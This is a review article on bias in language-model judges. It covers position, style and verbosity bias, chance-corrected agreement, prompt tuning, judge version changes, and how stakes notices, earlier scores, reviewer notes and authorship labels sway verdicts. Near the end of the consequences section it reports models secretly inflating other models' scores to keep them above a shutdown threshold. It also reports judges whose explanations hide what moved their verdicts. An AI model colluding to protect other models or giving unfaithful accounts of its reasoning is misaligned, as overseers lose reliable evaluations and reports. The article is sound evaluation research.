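# Measurement bias in evaluations judged by language models, and scoring methods derived from theory

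## What an LLM judge measures and how its errors are usually patched

A large language model (LLM) is a computer program that learns from large amounts of text and writes a reply to the text it receives. An LLM judge is an LLM that developers prompt to score, label or compare the outputs of other language models. Developers turned to these judges because open-ended questions have no answer key and human graders are slow and expensive. They now treat the verdicts as measurements of how useful a chatbot is, whether a summary is faithful to its source, or whether an AI agent (a system that carries out multi-step tasks) behaved safely.

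Some of the errors in these measurements follow a pattern. For example, a judge may give higher marks to longer answers or to whichever answer comes first in its prompt. Practitioners mostly respond with empirical tuning, which means changing the prompt, the rubric (the written grading instructions) or the judge model until the scores agree better with human labels on a sample. Theoretically grounded scoring instead starts from explicit assumptions, for instance about how often the judge errs, and derives a correction or a guarantee from them.

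### One transcript, three kinds of verdict

Suppose a museum's website says it opens at ten and is closed on Mondays. A visitor asks the museum's chatbot about coming on Monday morning, and the chatbot answers, "Yes, we open at ten." The recorded text of this exchange is the transcript. A judge checking the answer against the website could return a score, such as 2 out of 5 for faithfulness, or a label, such as "unfaithful". It could also compare the answer with another chatbot's reply, "We are closed on Mondays", and choose the other reply.

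The three formats can give conflicting results, so they are not interchangeable. Li, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs-as-Judges*, a survey of the field, note that a judge may give one answer a 5 and another a 4, yet prefer the second when it sees both together. A judge can also prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A.

Faithfulness is the construct in this example, the property the evaluation is meant to measure. Everything else in the judge's prompt is judge framing: the wording of the question, the scale, and any context, such as the consequences of the verdict. Metric construction is the set of choices that turn verdicts into a reported number. If a judge calls two answers a tie, an analyst can drop the pair, count half a win for each side, or treat "tie" as a third label, and each choice gives a different result.

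### Why more data does not remove bias

A simple model of a judge's score is s = q + b + e, where q is the true value of the construct, b is measurement bias (a systematic gap between score and construct) and e is noise that averages to zero. Averaging over n independent transcripts shrinks the noise in proportion to 1/√n but leaves b unchanged.

Suppose that 20% of an agent's transcripts contain a harmful action, and that the judge flags 90% of those and 10% of the harmless ones. On average, it will flag 0.9 × 20% + 0.1 × 80% = 26% of all transcripts. The standard error of that figure is about 4.4 percentage points with 100 transcripts and about 0.4 points with 10,000. The larger sample makes the estimate much more precise but doesn't reduce its 6-point bias.

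Asking the same judge several times helps little when its mistakes repeat. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) formed "juries" by sampling one model repeatedly and taking the majority verdict. On LLMBar, a set of answer pairs in which the worse answer has superficial appeal, the small model Qwen3-1.7B was right on 46.3% of pairs with one vote, 47.5% with three and 48.2% with five.

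### Position, verbosity, style and self-preference

The usual list of judge biases goes back to *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023). MT-Bench is a set of open-ended, multi-turn questions, with human votes on which of two models gave the better answer.

Position bias is a tendency to favour an answer because of where it appears in the prompt. To test for it, Zheng and colleagues used the same model to generate two similar answers to each question, and found that most judges favoured the first. Verbosity bias is a preference for longer answers even when the extra length adds nothing. To test for this, they added repetition to 23 answers that contained numbered lists. All the judges were susceptible, though GPT-4 was much less so than the others.

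Self-preference, which the 2023 study called self-enhancement bias, is a judge's tendency to favour its own outputs. Zheng and colleagues had too little data to determine whether it existed. In *MM-JudgeBias* (2026), a benchmark for judges that handle images as well as text, judges tended to score their own outputs higher, which suggests that the bias exists. Style bias is a preference for one form of presentation, such as headings and bullet points over plain paragraphs, when the content is the same.

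A judge can be very consistent and still have one of these biases. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) collected about 541,000 judgments from 21 judges across nine providers. Qwen 3 8B was the most repeatable judge tested, giving almost identical verdicts on repeated runs, with a reliability coefficient of 0.992 out of 1. Yet when it saw each MT-Bench pair in both orders, it chose the answer in one position about 69% of the time, compared with the 50% expected of an unbiased judge.

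### Agreement, corrected for chance

Researchers mostly validate LLM judges by measuring how often they agree with people. In their 2023 study, Zheng and colleagues reported that GPT-4 matched human votes more than 80% of the time, and that humans agreed with each other at a similar rate. How impressive these rates are depends on how often two raters would agree by chance.

Cohen's kappa corrects the agreement between two raters for the agreement expected by chance. It is κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e), where p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement that would result if each rater used each label as often as before but the two assigned labels independently. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

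If a judge and a human each call 90% of transcripts "safe", independent guessing would make them agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of transcripts. If they agree on 86%, kappa is (0.86 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.22. A judge that always answered "safe" would agree with the human on 90% of transcripts but have a kappa of zero. If both the judge and the human split their labels evenly between "safe" and "unsafe", 86% agreement would give a kappa of 0.72.

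Agreement between human raters is also lower after correcting for chance. Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025) found in *Rating Roulette* that people agreed with each other on 82.7% of MT-Bench comparisons, but that Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.478.

Norman and colleagues found a gap between raw agreement and kappa for all 21 of their judges. On MT-Bench, the gap ranged from 33.8 to 41.3 percentage points. The best judge by kappa, Gemini 3.1 Pro, had 84.9% raw agreement and a kappa of 0.511.

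Chance agreement explains only part of the gap, however. If the three labels (A, B and tie) were equally common, chance agreement would be about one third, and 84.9% raw agreement would give a kappa of roughly 0.77. The rest of the gap seems to arise because the raw figure excludes pairs that humans called a tie, whereas kappa evidently includes them, and most judges seldom answer "tie".

Soumik's *Judging the Judges* (2026) also supports this reading. It kept the ties in and found that Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed with humans on 66.0% of MT-Bench pairs, with a kappa of 0.455. For the same model, Norman and colleagues report 82.9% and 0.447. The two kappas are nearly equal, but raw agreement exceeds kappa by about 20 points in Soumik's study and 38 in Norman and colleagues'. Chance agreement rises when one label dominates, as the "safe" example shows, so Norman and colleagues are wrong to write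 that balanced labels raise it.

### What tuning achieves

Soumik offers the broadest comparison of common patches, testing nine strategies on five judges from 2024 and 2025. One is a plain prompt, used as the baseline. The others include a five-criterion rubric, an instruction to reason step by step, a reference answer, majority votes within one model family or across several, and judging each pair in both orders and recording a tie if the verdicts disagree. Two strategies combine several of these. The tests used 400 MT-Bench pairs, 200 LLMBar pairs and 375 purpose-built pairs.

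The best result on MT-Bench was 71.0% agreement with human votes (kappa 0.549), up from 63.5% with the plain prompt. It came from Gemini 2.5 Flash, a cheap mid-range model, using a single prompt for both rubric scores and step-by-step reasoning, run twice with the order of the answers swapped.

Soumik compared strategies with their baselines 20 times and corrected for multiple testing, because some of that many comparisons will look significant by luck. In a regression analysis, three gains remained significant after the correction: the combined strategy for Claude Sonnet 4 (+11.5 points) and Gemini 2.5 Flash (+7.5), and step-by-step reasoning for Claude (+7.3). Under McNemar's test, which uses only the items judged correctly with one prompt and incorrectly with the other, only the two combined-strategy gains did. No strategy made a detectable difference on MT-Bench for Gemini 2.5 Pro or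 GPT-4o.

Soumik used the purpose-built pairs to measure the biases directly. For style, the judge saw the same content once with formatting and once as plain prose, in both orders. The style score is the share of verdicts for formatted text minus the share for prose, so zero means no preference. It was +0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, +0.72 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, +0.68 for Claude, +0.40 for Llama 3.3-70B and +0.10 for GPT-4o. Position bias on a similar scale never exceeded 0.04. Readability probably doesn't fully explain the preference for formatting, because four of the five judges chose formatted text 73% to 97% of the time, while two human annotators chose it 57% of the time on a subset of 30 pairs. The check was small, and one of the annotators was Soumik, but the difference is large.

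The low figure for position bias needs caution because Soumik tested it with two identical answers, where "tie" is the obvious verdict. When Norman and colleagues used real pairs of different answers, Gemini 2.5 Flash chose the answer in one position 62.5% of the time. The two studies also differ on verbosity. Norman and colleagues found almost no correlation between length and verdict for any judge, including Llama 3.3 70B, whereas Soumik found that Llama strongly preferred answers with added filler (+0.44). Norman and colleagues let length vary naturally along with everything else in the answers, while Soumik kept the content roughly fixed. A judge therefore has no single position bias or verbosity bias, because the figure depends on the test used.

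A judge can also agree with humans more often and still be biased. The combined strategy raised Claude's agreement with humans by 11.5 points, but its style bias rose from 0.68 to 0.73, and its slight preference for shorter answers became a slight preference for longer ones.

Part of the problem may be the human labels that judges are tuned to match. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained simple predictors that use only the surface form of two answers, and these reproduced 67.4% of MT-Bench's human votes. If form alone predicts so many of the labels, a prompt can increase a judge's agreement with them by making the judge more responsive to form.

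Most bias tests use only harmless edits, but the same team also tested whether judges notice changes that matter, by editing scientific claims to go beyond the evidence. At a setting where seven judges kept their verdict after 94.5% of harmless edits, they changed it after only 31.9% of the edits that overstated a claim.

Elaborate tuning can even produce worse grades than no tuning. *Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026), from the research organisation RAND, compared five ways of grading open-ended work against a rubric, with expert grades as the standard. The simplest gives the judge the experts' rubric in a single prompt. The other four rewrite the rubric with a language model, grade each required item separately, break the rubric into weighted sub-criteria, or use DSPy, a tool that searches automatically for a better prompt.

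The plain rubric did best overall. On HarmBench, a collection of model responses to harmful requests, GPT-4.1 with the plain rubric missed the expert grade by 9.8% of the scale on average. The error was 43.6% with the rewritten rubric and 46.9% with the DSPy prompt. Other methods sometimes did better. For example, grading item by item cut the error of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a smaller model, from 26.3% to 15.5% on a set of biology questions.

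RAND's headline figure, a reduction in error of 9 to 25 points, compares the plain rubric with weaker judge models, so it does not measure what prompt tuning adds. Dev and colleagues suggest that the DSPy prompts overfitted, picking up peculiarities of the synthetic data used to tune them. To make that data, one language model wrote answers meant to earn a given grade, and the pipeline kept only those that a second model gave the same grade. A prompt that does well on this data agrees with the second model, which may not grade as the experts do.

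### When the task or the judge changes

Soumik's results also show how a patch performs when it is applied to a different task. The table gives the percentage agreement with the reference labels for the plain prompt and the combined strategy.

| Judge | MT-Bench, plain | MT-Bench, combined | LLMBar, plain | LLMBar, combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0 | 65.5 | 83.5 | 76.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 58.0 | 69.5 | 74.0 | 78.0 |
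| GPT-4o | 65.0 | 65.7 | 73.4 | 65.3 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 65.0 | 69.5 | 66.5 | 53.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.5 | 71.0 | 80.0 | 81.0 |

For Llama, a strategy that raised the score on MT-Bench by 4.5 points lowered it on LLMBar by 13, probably because the strategy declares a tie when the judge's verdict changes with the order of the answers. Humans called 24% of the sampled MT-Bench pairs a tie, so a tie is often the correct verdict on that dataset. In LLMBar one answer is always clearly better, so every tie counts as a mistake. A user could not have learned from the tuning procedure that a rule suited to MT-Bench's mix of labels would not suit LLMBar's.

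Changing the judge raises the same difficulty. Yang and colleagues held the answers and prompts fixed and varied the judge, using four sizes of Qwen3 and four successive releases of MiniMax's M2 series. They compared each judge with the next on three datasets of answer pairs, for 18 tests in total. The only reliable gains came from moving from Qwen3-1.7B to Qwen3-4B, on two of the datasets. Stronger judges were generally less biased, but MiniMax-M2.7 still changed 14.7% of its verdicts when the order of the two answers was swapped. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) similarly reports that newer versions of a model were not consistently better at judging search results under a fixed prompt.

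Replacing a judge model with a newer version can cause failures that an average score does not show. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang (2026) had older and newer versions of three open-weight models score the same research proposals. Qwen 3.6 was about a third of a standard deviation more lenient than Qwen 3.5. Mistral-Small 3.2 gave 93% of the proposals the same score, and 59% of the top-30% selection changed. It still wrote specific comments on each proposal, and its defect counts separated good proposals from flawed ones. Only the conversion of comments into scores had failed, and rewording the prompt restored part of the spread in scores.

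The remedy depends on how the new judge differs from the old one. If it is uniformly stricter or more lenient, adjusting the scale is enough. If it ranks proposals differently, no formula applied to the old scores can recover the new order, and the proposals need to be scored again. If it gives nearly everything the same score, Zhang and Yang advise against using it for that task. They propose making about 200 test calls on items of known quality to find out which case applies before the new judge scores anything important.

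### What a derived correction adds

Tuning selects the prompt that worked best for one judge on one sample. It doesn't show why that prompt worked, so when the judge or the task changes, users can do little except tune again. A correction derived from theory comes with the conditions under which it holds, and a user can check them.

In the jury experiment, Qwen3-32B was right 67.8% of the time on LLMBar. If its votes were independent, a majority of five would be right about 81% of the time. Yang and colleagues made a weaker assumption, that each item has its own probability of receiving a correct vote and that these probabilities follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. Its two parameters are α = ps and β = (1 − p)s, with s = 1/ρ − 1, where p is the judge's accuracy with a single vote and ρ is the correlation between errors in repeated votes. The jury's expected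 accuracy is then the probability that more than half of its votes are correct.

For the Qwen3 juries on LLMBar, ρ was between 0.944 and 0.972. At ρ = 0.95, the formula predicts that five votes from the judge with 67.8% accuracy will still be right only about 68% of the time. Across the juries on LLMBar, predictions that assumed independence missed the observed accuracy by a median of 7.8 points, compared with 0.8 for the corrected model. Under the formula, extra votes help only to the extent that their errors differ. Mixing model families did not make the errors differ enough, since those juries also did worse than independence would predict.

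Derived methods may still need labelled data. Yang and colleagues needed to know which verdicts were correct to estimate p or ρ. In the harmful-action example, someone could use the judge's two error rates to work back from 26% to the true 20%, but estimating those rates would require a calibration set, a collection of items with trusted labels. In both cases, the labels are used to estimate a quantity defined by the theory, so a user knows what to measure again when switching to a new judge. Other derived scores can be computed without labels, but showing that they track the construct still requires labels or other outside evidence.

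## Judges told what their verdict will cause, or who wrote the text

A judge's prompt often contains facts about the transcript along with the transcript itself. A developer might mention that the grades will decide whether a model is deployed, and an automated pipeline might include an earlier grade or the author's name. These additions are judge framing, and they can change a judge's verdict on the same text.

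### Four system prompts and one set of responses

In *Context Over Content*, Gupta, Nair and colleagues (2026) tested whether judges become more lenient when told what their verdicts will cause. They assembled 1,520 responses to prompts from HarmBench, MT-Bench and WildGuard, a collection of adversarial prompts from real use, and kept the responses the same throughout. The judges were Qwen2.5-72B, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1-32B, a smaller model that writes out its reasoning before it answers.

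The responses were of four types. "Correct" responses are helpful and harmless, refusals decline to help, and "jailbroken" responses are overtly harmful. "Incorrect" responses are subtly harmful or misleading. One, for example, explains which household chemicals react to give off toxic vapour but leaves out the safety advice. Gupta and colleagues call this type ambiguous but expect a careful judge to flag it.

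The three judges each labelled 1,520 responses "safe" or "unsafe" under four system prompts (the standing instructions that precede a user's message), giving 18,240 verdicts. The baseline prompt was "You are a helpful AI assistant." The other three each added a short notice: that models with consistently low scores would be retrained, that they would be permanently shut down, or that models with consistently high scores would be deployed to millions of users.

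The main measure is the verdict shift, the change in the percentage of "unsafe" verdicts:

ΔV = (100/N) × Σ (vᵢ with the notice − vᵢ at baseline)

Here N is the number of responses, and vᵢ is 1 if the judge calls response i unsafe and 0 if safe. A negative shift means the judge became more lenient.

The largest drop on the two safety benchmarks came from DeepSeek-R1 on incorrect HarmBench responses. It labeled 33.1% of them unsafe at baseline and 23.3% under the deployment notice, a drop of 9.8 points, or about 15 of 150 responses. The paper's abstract wrongly links this drop to the threats of retraining and shutdown. The table shows the shifts from the paper's full results, averaged over the three judges and three notices.

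| Response type | Unsafe at baseline, HarmBench | Mean shift, HarmBench | Mean shift, WildGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 9–14% | −2.0 | +0.2 |
| Incorrect | 33–39% | −5.9 | −1.3 |
| Jailbroken | 74–96% | −2.2 | −0.8 |
| Refusal | 0–1% | −0.6 | 0.0 |

The notices most affected verdicts on the subtly harmful responses, where the right verdict is least obvious. They had little effect on WildGuard. Gupta and colleagues report average shifts of −2.2 to −3.5 points across the two benchmarks, depending on the judge and the notice. Their detailed results average only −1.6 points, so the reported shifts are too large.

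### Why the deployment result came as a surprise

On HarmBench, the deployment notice made all three judges more lenient. Gupta and colleagues had expected it to make them stricter, because a mistaken "safe" verdict could put a harmful model in front of millions of people. Their explanation is that any mention of high stakes makes a judge avoid conflict, perhaps because training on human preferences has made models too agreeable.

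One simpler explanation is that the judge favours the model under evaluation. An "unsafe" verdict hurts that model's prospects under every notice, so such a judge would be lenient in all three cases. Another is that the notices may change how the judge interprets "safe". They all present the task as a safety evaluation, whereas the baseline system prompt gives no purpose, and the request for a verdict doesn't define the word. To isolate the effect of consequences, the experiment would need a fifth prompt that described the task as a safety audit without mentioning consequences.

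The MT-Bench results make this second explanation more plausible. MT-Bench questions are harmless, yet at baseline DeepSeek-V3 flagged 55.0% of refusals as unsafe, apparently using "unsafe" to mean something like "bad". With a notice in the prompt, it flagged refusals 3.8 to 11.3 points more often and incorrect answers 6.3 to 12.5 points less often, a combination that general leniency would not produce.

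### Testing the inference

Gupta and colleagues divide the HarmBench and WildGuard results into 72 cells, one for each combination of judge, benchmark, response type and notice. They call a cell lenient if its shift is zero or below, and count 58 lenient cells. If each cell were equally likely to be lenient or strict, the probability of seeing that many would be below 0.001 by a binomial test.

Their detailed results give a different count. The rate of unsafe verdicts fell in 46 cells, stayed the same in 10 and rose in 16. Even counting the ties, which are not evidence of leniency, the total is 56. A binomial test on the 62 cells that changed would still give a very small probability, but the test wrongly assumes that the cells are independent. The three notices share a baseline, and the three judges share the same responses. DeepSeek-V3, for instance, flagged one of the 150 HarmBench refusals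 at baseline and none under any notice, so a single verdict produced three "lenient" cells. A sounder test would group all the verdicts about each prompt as one unit.

The pattern is also uneven. On HarmBench the rate fell in 30 cells and rose in three, but on WildGuard it fell in 16 and rose in 13, and DeepSeek-V3 accounts for 10 of the 16 falls. Of the 46 falls across both benchmarks, 21 concern correct responses or refusals, which a judge should call safe, so in those cells the notice made the verdicts more accurate.

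It is also a weakness that each judge gave only one verdict per response and prompt, because judges can change their verdicts even when the prompt stays the same. In *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026), a study of the Arena-Hard benchmark, 21.2% of the outcomes for individual prompts changed on an identical rerun. *MAWILE* (2026) describes an audit tool that judges each original item several times before altering anything, to estimate this noise. Gupta and colleagues did apply McNemar's test to the five cells with the largest shifts and found significant changes. But they chose these from about 100 cells, and chance is most likely to have exaggerated the largest shifts.

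The paper claims that the bias doesn't show in the judge's reasoning. It bases this on a keyword search of the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, the only one of the three judges that writes out its reasoning. The search covered terms including "retrain", "decommission", "millions of users" and "consequence", and found no match in 4,560 verdicts. It could easily have missed a paraphrase such as "this is an important audit".

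A count of exactly zero is also suspicious, because the list contains "production", "permanently" and "consequence", which should turn up by chance in thousands of discussions of dangerous chemicals and other harms. The search may not have covered the full reasoning text. The paper also reports that no verdicts were missing, but its tables account for only 3,460 of the 4,560.

The experiment therefore gives reasonable evidence that the notices made these judges somewhat more lenient on HarmBench, but weak evidence for anything broader. All three judges are open-weight models from 2024 and early 2025, and there seems to be no published replication with newer ones. The nearest evidence is *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, a study of models such as GPT 5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. According to Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026), some of the models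 studied inflated the scores of weaker models to keep them above a shutdown threshold.

### Earlier scores left in the prompt

Many systems have a model revise an answer until a judge accepts it, and the judge's earlier scores may stay in its prompt. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) tested how those scores affect the judge's later ones. Anchoring is the tendency to shift an estimate towards a number one has just seen, even an uninformative one.

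The researchers wrote 20 tasks in summarisation, code review, creative writing and factual question answering, and used one fixed answer for each. Eight judges scored the answers from 0 to 5, with 4 as the threshold for acceptance. In the baseline condition, the prompt contained no history. In the second, it described the answer as a revision. In the third, it also gave an attempt number and an earlier score, drawn at random from the range below 4. The researchers repeated every combination of task, judge and condition 100 times at each of four temperatures (settings that control how random a model's output is), for a total of 192,000 attempted evaluations.

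The table compares the third condition with the baseline.

| Judge | Change in mean score | Change in acceptance rate (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | −0.706 | −22.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | −0.411 | −14.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −0.269 | −4.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | −0.254 | −3.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.233 | −8.9 |
| Gemma-2-9B | −0.072 | −5.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | −0.025 | +0.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.009 | +4.2 |

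For every judge except Llama-3.1-8B, the 95% confidence interval for the change in score lies below zero. These intervals are more trustworthy than the binomial test in *Context Over Content* because Kapetanovic and colleagues treated the 20 tasks, rather than the thousands of repeated calls, as independent.

Whether the effect is anchoring is less clear. Anchoring should make an earlier score of 1 lower the new score more than a 3.9 would. On one creative-writing task, GPT-4.1's average fell from 5.00 to about 4.36, almost regardless of the earlier score. On a summarisation task, lower earlier scores did lead to lower new ones. The judge may respond mainly to being told that a previous attempt failed, and the number itself may matter only on some tasks. The design can't separate these effects because the third condition added both an attempt number and the score.

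The researchers also used 441 human-labelled items from a system that checks messaging campaigns for prohibited content. An older classifier had mislabelled 222 of them. GPT-4.1 corrected 21.6% of these errors when its prompt omitted the classifier's label, but only 11.3% when the prompt included it. Inserting a wrong label for the 219 items that the classifier had labelled correctly lowered GPT-4.1's accuracy from 76.3% to 68.5%. Every label included in the prompts was wrong, so the experiment did not measure how much a correct label might help.

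An instruction to disregard the history worked in one setting but not in another. With the instruction, GPT-4.1 was 74.4% accurate on those 219 items whether or not a wrong label was present. On the summarisation task, the earlier scores lowered its rating by 0.46 points with the instruction and 0.43 without it. Asking for step-by-step reasoning increased the drop to 0.63 points.

### A reviewer's note, for judges that can check

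*Grounded but Not Immune* (Brown, Pahwa and colleagues, 2026) tested whether judges resist such hints when they can inspect the evidence themselves. Four judges, including Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, received the full record of an agent's run and tools to examine the files, databases or code it had worked on. Each judge assessed every run three times, and the majority verdict served as the baseline. The researchers then added a note claiming that a domain expert had already reviewed the run and reached the opposite verdict.

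The note overturned up to 40% of correct verdicts, depending on the judge and the dataset, and 18% for Sonnet 4.6 across all five datasets. Some of these reversals may be noise, since a pass/fail verdict that changes by chance can only change to the one in the note. A further test addressed this by having Sonnet 4.6 mark which kinds of error a run contained. It marked many more when a note asserted that those errors were present. A note that named a source without asserting anything had about the same effect as a placebo of equal length.

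Brown and colleagues had three language models compare each reversed verdict with the judge's baseline run. In 67% to 75% of the Claude judges' harmful reversals, the judge had investigated about as thoroughly as in the baseline run and reached the right conclusion, but then deferred to the note.

Challenging a judge's verdict can have a similar effect. *Jagged Judges* (2026), from Meta, tested nine frontier models on items chosen to be difficult. Trivial edits, such as adding a random string to the prompt, changed 2% to 9% of verdicts on average. A single scripted challenge, such as a claim that other reviewers disagreed, changed 32% of GPT-5's verdicts but only 7% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's. The problem persists in recent models, but its size varies widely among them.

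### Labels for author and date

Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Who Never Admits*, tested the effect of labels describing a text's origin. Six judges chose the better of two texts in 100 pairs from ELI5, a set of plain-language answers to factual questions, and 100 pairs from LitBench, a set of creative writing. After the two texts, the prompt gave each an invented label, such as a date of 1950 for one and 2025 for the other. The researchers then swapped the labels and asked again.

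Their measure is how much more often the judge chose the first text when it carried the favoured label. GPT-4o's figure for recency on ELI5 was 30 points. A judge would get that figure if it chose a text 65% of the time when the text was labelled 2025 and 35% of the time when it was labelled 1950. Random reversals tend to cancel out in this measure, which is an advantage over counting changed verdicts.

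On LitBench, the preference for newer text ranged from 9 points for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 71 for Claude 3 Haiku. The preference for "human" over "LLM" authorship ranged from 7 to 45 points, and the preference for an "educated" author from 8 to 74. Labels for gender and ethnicity had small effects with no consistent direction.

In *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026), both texts in each pair came from the same model, so the labels did not reflect a real difference in origin. For three of the five judges, the labels still moved 42% to 49% of verdicts towards the favoured label.

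Marioriyad and colleagues also checked whether the judges' explanations mentioned the labels. They usually did not, but on ELI5, Qwen3-235B mentioned the date in 57% of its explanations and the author's education in 76%. Gemma-3-27B mentioned the author's ethnicity in 25%, although that label had no net effect on its choices. A judge's explanation is therefore a poor guide to what influenced its verdict, since it can omit a label that changed the verdict or mention one that had no effect.

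Such cues can also push different judges in opposite directions. In *The Judge is Part of the Experiment* (2026), seeing other AI agents' answers led some judges to rate the same answer higher and others to rate it lower, so no single adjustment would correct all of them.

### Judges that keep their verdict when the rules change

The judges discussed so far respond too readily, but *Safety Is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (Alloula, Licini and colleagues, 2026) reports the opposite problem. Its 13 judges, three of them built specifically for safety classification, had to decide whether a user's request was safe under a stated policy.

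In one experiment, researchers commissioned 194 English prompts containing slang or events from after July 2024, when the training data of many of the judges ended, so that a judge could not reliably assess a prompt without an explanation of the new term. Adding the explanation raised the average F1 score by 0.06, or about 10%. (F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines how many unsafe prompts a judge catches with how often its warnings are right.) Shuffling the explanations so that each prompt came with an irrelevant one barely changed performance.

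Another experiment changed the policy so that any mention of self-harm counted as safe and any mention of sexual content counted as unsafe. In a stricter variant, even neutral information about a sensitive subject counted as unsafe. On 779 prompts in French, Arabic, Korean and Japanese, the judges changed about 5% of their verdicts, although the new policies should have changed more than 15%. Removing the policy hardly changed their accuracy under the standard definition, so they had probably been applying a notion of safety learned in training.

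Most of the judges could follow an unusual policy under which only ball sports were unsafe. When the researchers kept the content of the altered safety policies but changed the labels from "safe" and "unsafe" to "class 1" and "class 2", the judges made more than twice as many of the required changes. The word "safe" seems to trigger the standard the judges had learned.

Irrelevant explanations did no harm here, although irrelevant scores, notes and labels did a lot elsewhere, probably because an explanation of unrelated slang doesn't suggest a verdict, whereas a failing score or an expert's opinion does. The placebo result from Brown and colleagues fits this account. The strength of the judge's existing view also matters. Alloula and colleagues found that judges changed their verdicts more often on prompts with unfamiliar words, and Gupta and colleagues saw the largest shifts on ambiguous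 responses.

### Invariance and sensitivity

Taken together, these experiments imply two requirements. Let f(x, c) be the judge's verdict on transcript x when its prompt includes context c.

- **Invariance to irrelevant context:** if c contains no information about the construct, f(x, c) should equal the verdict without c.
- **Sensitivity to relevant context:** if c changes the right verdict, or supplies a fact needed to reach it, f(x, c) should change accordingly.

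Hiding everything except the transcript prevents the biases above by making the judge perfectly invariant to c, but it also prevents the judge from responding when c matters. If a new policy changes the right verdict on 15% of prompts, a judge that never sees it and applies the old policy perfectly will be right on only 85% of prompts. In the museum example, a judge without access to the website couldn't tell whether the chatbot's answer was faithful.

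Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, measured the harm from hiding too much from a judge. A system revised its answers using feedback from a judge that could not see the material the answers had to comply with. The revised answers were worse than the originals on both question answering and instruction following, and on instruction following they got worse with every round.

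Telling the judge to be sceptical has a similar drawback. Brown and colleagues added one line saying that earlier reviews might be unreliable and that the judge should reach its own conclusion. With this line, the note overturned 5% of Sonnet 4.6's correct verdicts, down from 18%, but it also corrected only 12% of its wrong verdicts, down from 30%.

Whether the warning improves accuracy depends on how often the judge is right on its own. Suppose the judge is right on 80 of 100 runs and, as in the experiment, every note contradicts it. Without the warning, the notes spoil about 14 correct verdicts and repair 6 wrong ones. With the warning, they spoil 4 and repair about 2, so accuracy is clearly higher. If the judge is right on only 50 runs, the warning lowers accuracy, because the notes spoil 9 verdicts and repair 15 without it, but spoil 2 or 3 and repair 6 with it.

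Choosing a different judge doesn't remove the conflict either. Alloula and colleagues found that the judges that changed their verdicts most in response to relevant explanations also tended to change them most in response to irrelevant ones.

Whether context is relevant also depends on where it came from. Kapetanovic and colleagues drew their earlier scores at random, so the scores carried no information about the answers, but the judges had no way to detect this. A real failing grade for an earlier draft would be some evidence about the next one. A 1950 date could also be a fair reason to doubt a scientific explanation, and five of the six judges in the labelling study preferred newer text more strongly for factual answers than for stories. The person designing the evaluation should decide what counts as irrelevant, because that person knows how the information got into the prompt.

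An invariance test needs repeated baseline verdicts and a placebo of similar length and tone, while a sensitivity test needs items whose correct verdict is known to differ between contexts. The experiments on consequences, earlier scores and authorship had no items of the second kind, so a judge whose verdicts depended only on the text would have passed all three.

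## Changing the question's wording or the direction of the scale

Even when a judge sees only the transcript, a developer must choose how to word the question ("Is this answer safe?" or "Is this answer unsafe?") and whether 5 is the best score or the worst. These choices don't change the construct being measured, so they shouldn't change the verdict.

### Why a question and its reverse are not enough

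Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, tested how much yes/no answers depend on the form of the question. The study put 20 moral dilemmas, on subjects such as assisted dying and sacrificing some people to save others, to ten models from the Claude, GPT and Gemini families. The models were run in 23 configurations with different reasoning settings, totaling 1.35 million calls. Each dilemma offers a choice between an action based on costs and benefits and one based on a moral rule.

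Suppose one prompt asks "Do you approve?" of the cost-benefit course, and a separate prompt asks "Do you oppose?" Both tell the model to answer yes or no. Let p₊ be the probability that the model endorses the course when "yes" expresses endorsement, and p₋ the probability when "no" does. Then:

z = p₊ + p₋ − 1

b = p₊ − p₋

Here z measures the model's stance and b measures its bias. A model that always endorses the course has z = 1 and b = 0, while one that answers "no" to everything has z = 0 and b = −1.

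A pair of opposite questions can reveal a bias but not its source. A model that answers "no" to both might tend to choose the word "no", to choose the last option in the prompt, which is also "no", or to reject whatever the question proposes, regardless of the word or its position. All three tendencies produce the same answers in this format. A single question is even harder to interpret, because "no" could also be the model's real stance.

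### Crossing the question, the order and the label

To isolate the effect of position, Huang also ran both questions with "no" before "yes", which makes four forms (a 2 × 2 design). If b₁ is the bias with "yes" first and b₂ the bias with "no" first, then:

word term = (b₁ + b₂) / 2

position term = (b₁ − b₂) / 2

Swapping the order of the options reverses the sign of a preference for the first or last option but not of a preference for a word. Half the sum of the biases measured in the two orders therefore gives the word term, and half their difference gives the position term. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 with reasoning off, the bias was −0.91 with "yes" first and about −0.48 with "no" first. This gives a word term of −0.70, a strong pull towards "no", and a position term of −0.21, a weaker pull towards the last option.

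A word term of −0.70 means that Sonnet 4.5 answered "yes" only 15% of the time across the four forms. A consistent model answers "yes" half the time, whatever its stance, because the two questions call for opposite answers.

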